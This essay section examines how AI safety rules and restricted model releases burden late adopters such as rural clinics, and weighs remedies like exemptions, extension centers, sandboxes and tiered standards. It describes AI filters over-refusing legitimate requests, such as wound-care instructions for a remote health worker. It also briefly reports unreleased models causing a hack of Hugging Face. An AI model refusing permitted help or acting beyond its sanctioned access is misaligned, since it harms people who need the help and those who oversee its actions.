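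Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* that staff were debating whether the companies should keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training stronger models. Neither company had announced a plan. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

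If the companies kept their best models to themselves, even rich hospitals would become late adopters. The gap between a city hospital and a village clinic might narrow, while both fell further behind the developers. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Narrower products would probably reach paying businesses and scientists first, since Mills mentions enterprise work, science and mathematics as likely fields.

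Late adopters also have the most to gain from caution. A clinic that cannot tell when its software is wrong should not be using a model that its developer struggles to control. But people can still be harmed by a model they have no access to. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

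### Filters that treat a region as a risk

Companies also restrict people who already use their services. *Closing the AI equity gap* (Massally and Louie, 2024), an article for the UN Development Programme, describes safety rules that classify whole regions or types of user as risky. A payment company may freeze a transfer from such a region, leaving a small employer unable to pay wages or rent. A shop may wait a long time to appear on Google Maps because Google cannot easily confirm its address or verify documents in the local language. Online marketplaces may block a seller's listing with an automatic keyword filter and accept appeals only in English.

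These are typical scenarios, and Massally and Louie do not count how often they happen. A regional filter can catch many honest people even where fraud is unusually common. Suppose 2 percent of sellers in one region are fraudsters, four times the rate elsewhere. A company that freezes payments to everyone in that region delays 49 honest sellers for each fraudster it catches. If a freeze costs an honest seller $20 and stops $500 of fraud, the company prevents $500 of loss by imposing $980 on others. At $2,000 per fraud, the freeze would be worth its cost, and some of the victims it protected might live in the same region. A company that bears the fraud losses but not the honest sellers' losses, such as unpaid rent, will tend to freeze too many payments.

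Massally and Louie think AI systems have a similar bias built in. Companies usually give early access to researchers and users in technologically advanced countries, and what they mark as harmful shapes the filters for later users. For example, if testers in a city mark detailed instructions for treating a wound as dangerous because anyone there can see a doctor, the system will refuse the same question from a health worker who is a day's travel from the nearest doctor.

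They add that a user can contest a blocked account on many platforms but has no comparable way to contest an AI filter, so content that early users flagged may stay hidden for good. This is overstated, because developers do revise their models. In September 2026, Anthropic updated two of its models, partly in response to complaints that they refused too readily. But Anthropic was trying to win customers before its stock market listing, and a complaint from a health worker on a free account would probably have carried less weight.

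## Remedies: exemptions, delays, shared services and fallbacks

A lawmaker who expects a safety rule to burden late adopters most can exempt them, give them more time, help them comply or keep a fallback available. Most of these remedies are older than AI, and their history on farms and in doctors' offices shows who paid for them and how they went wrong.

### Exempting small farms

In 2010 Congress was about to let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set safety standards for growing fruit and vegetables. To help small farms, Senators Jon Tester and Kay Hagan won an exemption for growers who sell mostly to local customers. According to Food Safety News' *More food producers exempt from FSMA under Tester-Hagen* (2018), Congress would have been far less likely to pass the law without the exemption.

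A farm qualifies for an exemption from the FDA's produce safety rule if it sells less than $500,000 of food a year, adjusted for inflation, and most of that goes directly to consumers or to nearby shops and restaurants. It must still give buyers its name and address, and the FDA can withdraw the exemption after an outbreak. Bovay, Ferrier and Zhen (2018), in *Estimated Costs for Fruit and Vegetable Producers*, calculated what the rule would cost farms of different sizes.

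| Yearly produce sales | Cost of the rule as a share of sales |
|---|---|
| Over $3.45 million | 0.3% |
| $500,000 to $700,000 | 4.2% |
| $250,000 to $500,000 | 6.0% |
| $25,000 to $250,000 | 6.8% |
| $25,000 to $250,000, with the partial exemption | 2.4% |

At these rates, the exemption saves a farm with $100,000 of sales about $4,400 a year. The actual saving is probably smaller, because the estimates assume that no farm was already taking any of the required precautions.

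The FDA's early counts suggest that customers lost little protection overall. About 73 percent of produce farms would be fully or partly exempt, Food Quality & Safety reported in 2013. But the farms that had to follow the whole rule probably grew about 85 percent of the produce that makes people ill, according to Food Safety News' *Nearly 80 percent of produce growers to be exempt*. Exempt farms may take precautions anyway. Adalja and Lichtenberg (2015) surveyed growers and found that small farms were as likely as large ones to use food safety measures, although the measures cost them more. These sources don't show whether customers of exempt farms fell ill more often after the rule took effect.

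The case for exempting a clinic's AI tool is weaker. A shopper who gets ill from a local farmer's lettuce may work out where it came from and stop buying it, but a patient may never learn that the tool missed her disease.

### Staying below the line

Federal clean water rules, tightened in 2003, are stricter for farms with at least 2,500 hogs. In *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations*, Sneeringer and Key (2011) looked for farms that had stayed small to avoid the stricter rules. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Going Half Hog* (2012), they found that in 2007 about 7.7 percent of farms that would otherwise have had between 2,500 and 5,000 hogs kept fewer than 2,500. The share was 10.5 percent among new farms, probably because farmers who have not yet built their barns can choose the size freely.

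*Size-based regulation and water quality* (Chen, Lade and colleagues, 2025) measured pollution in Iowa's rivers and found that exempting mid-sized farms from a Clean Water Act rule may have cancelled the benefit of regulating large ones. Ammonia fell by 6 to 8 percent downstream of the large farms but rose downstream of the exempt mid-sized farms, which had multiplied. The rule had little detectable effect on the state's water overall. In Ohio State University's *Study Uncovers the Impact of Clean Water Act Regulations on Water Quality* (2025), the researchers said the rule had encouraged new farms to open just below the size limit.

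An exemption from an AI rule would be harder to exploit if it were based on what the tool does and how many people it affects, rather than on the size of the organisation. A hospital is unlikely to close beds to escape a rule, but a software vendor could more easily split itself into several small companies, and a hospital chain could register each clinic separately.

### Extra time

The produce rule also gave smaller farms later deadlines, according to *Produce Safety*, a Congressional Research Service report. A delay costs the government almost nothing, but the people the rule is meant to protect have to wait for its protection.

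Extra time works when people will soon have the capacity they lack, as when a farmer can attend a training course before the deadline. Otherwise, a regulator could start a rule only once a measured condition is met. For example, a benefits office might close its counter in a district only after 95 percent of claimants there had made a claim through the app. The office would have a reason to help people get connected but also to overstate the figure, so another body should measure it.

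### Sending someone to help

Federal payments helped persuade American doctors to adopt electronic health records, but a two-doctor practice had nobody to choose or install a system. From 2010 the government therefore funded 62 Regional Extension Centers. Their staff visited small practices, helped them pick software, reorganised office work around it and checked its security, according to *Regional Extension Centers*, published by ONC, the federal health technology office. The visits were usually free to the doctors.

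Health Data Management's *As funding ends, Regional Extension Centers adjust business models* reports that the centers cost more than $700 million and helped over 120,000 providers qualify for the first stage of payments. That comes to about $5,800 per provider. The centers also reached the places that needed them, with four in five critical access hospitals and more than half of rural providers in their network.

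In the official evaluation, 89 percent of the centers' clients adopted electronic records, compared with 58 percent of other providers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *RECs had 'positive impact' on EHR adoption, MU*. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 68 percent of clients received first-stage payments, compared with 12 percent of the others. Some of the difference must come from the doctors themselves, since a practice that asks for help with a new system has usually decided that it wants one. However, *Rural primary care practices and meaningful use of electronic health records* (2014) found that clients came disproportionately from rural and poor counties, where adoption was harder. The centers probably made a real difference, but a smaller one than the gap in payments.

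Researchers in New York City followed 3,300 doctors at 600 practices in poor neighbourhoods. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors who had electronic records but little or no help did not improve their care, while those who had at least eight assistance visits did better on measures such as breast cancer screening. HealthExec's *Small practices need help to improve outcomes with EHRs* reports that these gains were small, covered only a few measures and took at least nine months to appear.

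When the federal money ran out, the centers began charging fees, although most had doubted that small practices would pay. Staff the government had trained to help rural practices left for large hospitals and software companies.

AI support on this model would suit a capacity duty well because it provides the person a clinic lacks, but it would not be cheap. The hypothetical assessor in the example of the two hospitals charged $4,000 a site, and the extension centers spent more than that on each clinician. The centers did much more than test software, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a budget that covers one visit per clinic is probably too small. The help would also have to be permanent, because AI changes after installation.

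### Shared testing and sandboxes

Hospitals can also pool their testing. The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, which compares the output of imaging software at many hospitals with their radiologists' reports. A small hospital can then see whether its software does worse than the same product elsewhere. But a clinic with no radiologist has no reports to compare, so shared monitoring is least useful where the software is used in place of an expert. Such a clinic would need a radiologist elsewhere to read a sample of its scans.

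The World Bank recommends that poor countries share expensive laboratories with their neighbours, since they need access to testing more than they need their own laboratories. For AI, this works only if the shared laboratory has data from each country's patients, because the British model that failed in Viet Nam would have passed a test on British records.

A regulatory sandbox is a different kind of shared service, in which a company tries a new product on real customers while the regulator watches and sometimes relaxes the rules. Britain's financial regulator opened the first well-known one in 2016. The EU AI Act requires member states to provide AI sandboxes, mostly free for small firms, and leaves participants liable for any harm they cause.

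Regulators have reported that running a sandbox costs from $25,000 to over $1 million. Rwanda had raised only $1.2 million for its entire AI policy by the end of 2023, so a $1 million sandbox would have used up most of the money, and if it admitted ten firms, it would cost $100,000 per firm. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that British financial firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering the sandbox, which shows that investors liked them but is little evidence of safety. A sandbox also helps companies that have a product to test, which a clinic with two nurses usually doesn't.

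### Adapt, align, author

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* is about standards, the agreed rules for measuring, connecting and making things. It recommends that countries whose firms and inspectors have little capacity adapt international standards to local conditions, then align their rules with the international ones as capacity grows. It also recommends that countries at every stage help write new international standards in fields they know well, as Ethiopia does for its grain, teff.

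Starting with a low standard keeps costs down. Meeting a standard and proving it can cost a firm in a developing country as much as $425,000. Firms also need auditors to verify compliance, and Ethiopia has fewer than 100 accredited for the main international standards, while Germany has 12,000. If a government copies a strict rule under those conditions, small firms may leave the formal economy, and inspectors may enforce the rule selectively or take bribes.

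Exporters cannot delay meeting the full standard, because foreign buyers already demand it. The report's policy chapter, *Making Standards a Springboard for Development, Rather Than a Straitjacket*, therefore suggests separate rules for exports and for the home market. It also favours standards with several levels. In Kenya, simplified versions of an international farming standard let growers begin with what they can manage and work towards the rest.

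The World Bank's model case is Rwanda's Zamukana Ubuziranenge programme, which the national standards board launched in 2017. For a small firm that makes fruit juice, for example, the board compares the juice and the firm's working practices with the standard, using laboratory tests where necessary. It then trains the owner where the firm falls short, helps her fix the problems and pays the application costs. If the juice passes, she can print the board's quality mark on the bottle, and other countries in the East African Community recognise the mark.

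Bai, Bassi and colleagues (2026), in *Striving of for quality*, report that the number of certified firms in Rwanda rose from 21 in 2014 to 422 in 2025. They compared the tax records of certified firms with those of similar uncertified ones. Two years after certification, revenue was about 35 percent higher than expected without it, and employment about 30 percent higher. But certified firms were already larger and more likely to trade abroad, and some may have sought certification because they were growing. The comparison also includes every certified firm, whether or not the programme had helped it. Bai and colleagues call the results suggestive and plan to choose participants at random in the next phase.

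The gains in the Rwandan study came from product certificates. Firms that had certified only their management systems, meaning their procedures and paperwork, showed no significant improvement. A developer's test results on local patients are closer to a product certificate, while much of what the EU asks of AI developers is closer to a management system. The study measured sales, though, and buyers' trust in a label does not show that the product is safer.

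### Second-class standards

A country that adapts a standard to a lower level may never raise it, as the World Bank acknowledges. Local companies can capture the process, water down the rule and resist later changes, so the Bank advises adapting a standard only when a country cannot first build the capacity to meet the full version. Rwanda faces a further risk because one board sets standards, certifies firms and coaches them. In lower-middle-income countries, testing and certification can bring in nearly 40 percent of a standards body's income, which gives it a reason to pass paying customers.

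Vehicle emissions rules are the best evidence that standards can start low and rise over time. The EU went from Euro 1 to Euro 7 over about three decades, and China and India also tightened their limits in steps (CEN-CENELEC, *The World Bank dedicates flagship publication to standards*, 2026). But cars were getting cleaner worldwide in those years, and manufacturers could buy the necessary technology from abroad, whereas nobody can import a nurse's ability to notice that software is wrong in the same way.

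An AI rule could limit the danger by setting the higher levels and their dates at the start. It could also reduce some duties and keep others unchanged. For example, a village clinic might keep one page of records where a city hospital keeps a full log, while the developer has to show the same accuracy for both groups of patients. The patients' protection would then depend less on the clinic's size, and the developer would pay for more of it.

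### Tools that need less

A developer can change the tool instead of the rule. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) uses "small AI" for cheap tools that run on ordinary devices and solve one local problem. Examples include phone software that identifies crop pests from a photograph and handheld devices that screen for tuberculosis without a constant internet connection. Development funds and governments usually pay for these tools. The World Bank is promoting its own projects in the paper, and it reports learning gains for tutoring software but no comparable figures for the farming and tuberculosis tools.

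A tool that works offline is hard to correct. If the developer discovers that it misses a common form of tuberculosis, the clinics that rarely connect to the internet will get the corrected version last, and the developer may not know how many of them are still using the old one. A regulator could require such tools to show the date of their last update and to stop working after a fixed period without an update. The limit would have to be generous, because a clinic that couldn't connect in time would again have no screening device.

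Voice calls let people use AI without a smartphone or the ability to read. In December 2024 OpenAI opened a US phone number for talking to ChatGPT from any phone, including a landline, with 15 free minutes a month. But speech recognition is often worse in small languages and dialects, and a caller cannot reread the answer or easily show it to a nurse. For medical questions, the service could also text the answer so that someone else could check it.

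### A right to another route

Some laws require organisations to keep an alternative to a digital channel. Under the EU's 2024 digital identity law, member states must offer people a digital wallet, an app that proves who they are, by the end of 2026. Using the wallet is voluntary. People without one must still be able to use public and private services with other existing means of identification, and services may not disadvantage them.

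An obligation to provide another existing means could be met with another app. A 2024 Brussels region law prevents this for the region's public bodies by requiring them to offer a counter, a telephone line and contact by post alongside their online services.

The taxpayer or the company pays for the older route, which, like a copper telephone network, costs more per user as people leave it. A counter that costs $200,000 a year costs $10 a visit with 20,000 visitors and $100 a visit with 2,000. A manager will then be tempted to cut its opening hours until people can no longer use it in practice, even though they still have the right to. Sharing one counter among the tax office, the benefits office and the post office would spread the cost.

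A fallback can also allow the fraud that the digital check was meant to stop. In Jharkhand, a dealer allowed to hand out grain on paper whenever a fingerprint failed could invent failures and sell the grain. Auditors could check for this by phoning or visiting a sample of the households on his paper list. That is slower than a fingerprint scan, but it puts the burden of catching the dealer on the state instead of on people whose worn fingertips the scanner can't read.

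### Rural proofing

Rural proofing means checking, before a policy starts, how it will work where people live far apart and services are limited. *Making Rural Communities Visible in Artificial Intelligence Through Rural Proofing*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes it for AI in Kansas. State agencies would list the AI systems that affect benefits and care, and review each important one before buying or expanding it. Vendors would have to explain how their tools perform in rural areas and where people review the results.

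One proposed check is whether a system wrongly treats low use of a service as low need. For example, software might send visiting nurses wherever people made the most hospital visits last year. A county 80 miles from the nearest hospital would get no nurses if the long drive kept its visits low. An overall accuracy score would not reveal the error, because the software correctly predicts how many people will go to hospital.

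The review mainly takes staff time, and the memo includes a request for money so that small rural offices can take part. The practice has a mixed record elsewhere. England has had a form of rural proofing since 2000, and in 2019 a House of Lords committee criticised it as often superficial and too late to change anything. Kansas could make the review more than a formality by refusing to pay for any system that has not passed it.

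### Paying for access to AI

A government could also subsidise access to AI for everyone, as the United States does with telephone service. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in 2024 that each person might receive a share of a future model's computing power, to use, sell or give away. In 2025 The Guardian reported that he and Britain's technology secretary had discussed giving the whole country the paid version of ChatGPT, at a cost of up to £2 billion, or about £29 a person. The government did not pursue the idea.

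American broadband offers a precedent. The Affordable Connectivity Program paid up to $30 a month towards the internet bills of poorer households, and about 23 million had enrolled when its money ran out in 2024. Republican critics in Congress, including Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, objected that most of the money had gone to households that already had broadband. The FCC answered with a survey in which about two thirds of enrolled households said they had previously had no connection or an unreliable one. Both sides could be partly right, because a household that loses service whenever it misses a bill may count as connected one month and not the next.

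The critics' point is stronger for chatbots, which have free versions. A subsidy for the paid version would go mainly to people who already use AI, and it would commit public money to one company's product. In Kenya, even free electricity connections changed little for families who could not afford appliances. Estonia chose a narrower approach in 2025, pairing AI access for secondary-school students with training for their teachers.

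### Matching remedies to rules

Subsidies and exemptions are the easiest remedies to announce, but each leaves at least one of the four kinds of rule almost untouched.

| Remedy | Capacity duty | AI-only channel | Duty to use AI | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption by size | Removes the cost and the check | Works only if it exempts people, not offices | Excuses even clinics that could use the tool | Risky, since it admits unvetted users |
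| Extra time | Works if staff or guidance are coming | No help without a signal | Works if the tool is coming | Lengthens the wait for small users |
| Visiting advisers | Best fit, while funding lasts | Can help people make claims | Can make the tool usable | Can help small utilities qualify |
| Shared testing | Cuts the cost per site | Can show whom a check wrongly rejects | Gives courts local figures | A joint security team could hold access |
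| Sandbox | Helps developers more than clinics | Can expose exclusion in a small trial | Little effect | Could admit a few small users under supervision |
| Standards with levels | Good fit if the levels rise | Little effect | Can match the duty to local resources | Could grant access in stages |
| Small AI and voice calls | Lowers equipment needs, not the need to check | Reaches people without smartphones | May bring the duty sooner | A weaker substitute |
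| Right to another route | Little effect | Best fit, if the route is truly offline | Protects patients' choice, not the doctor | Little effect |
| Rural proofing | Finds duties that small offices cannot meet | Finds districts that would lose access | Shows where the tool works badly | Can show which services vetting leaves out |
| Subsidised access | Helps only if it pays for testing | Helps with price, not coverage | Weakens the excuse of cost | No effect, since price is not the barrier |
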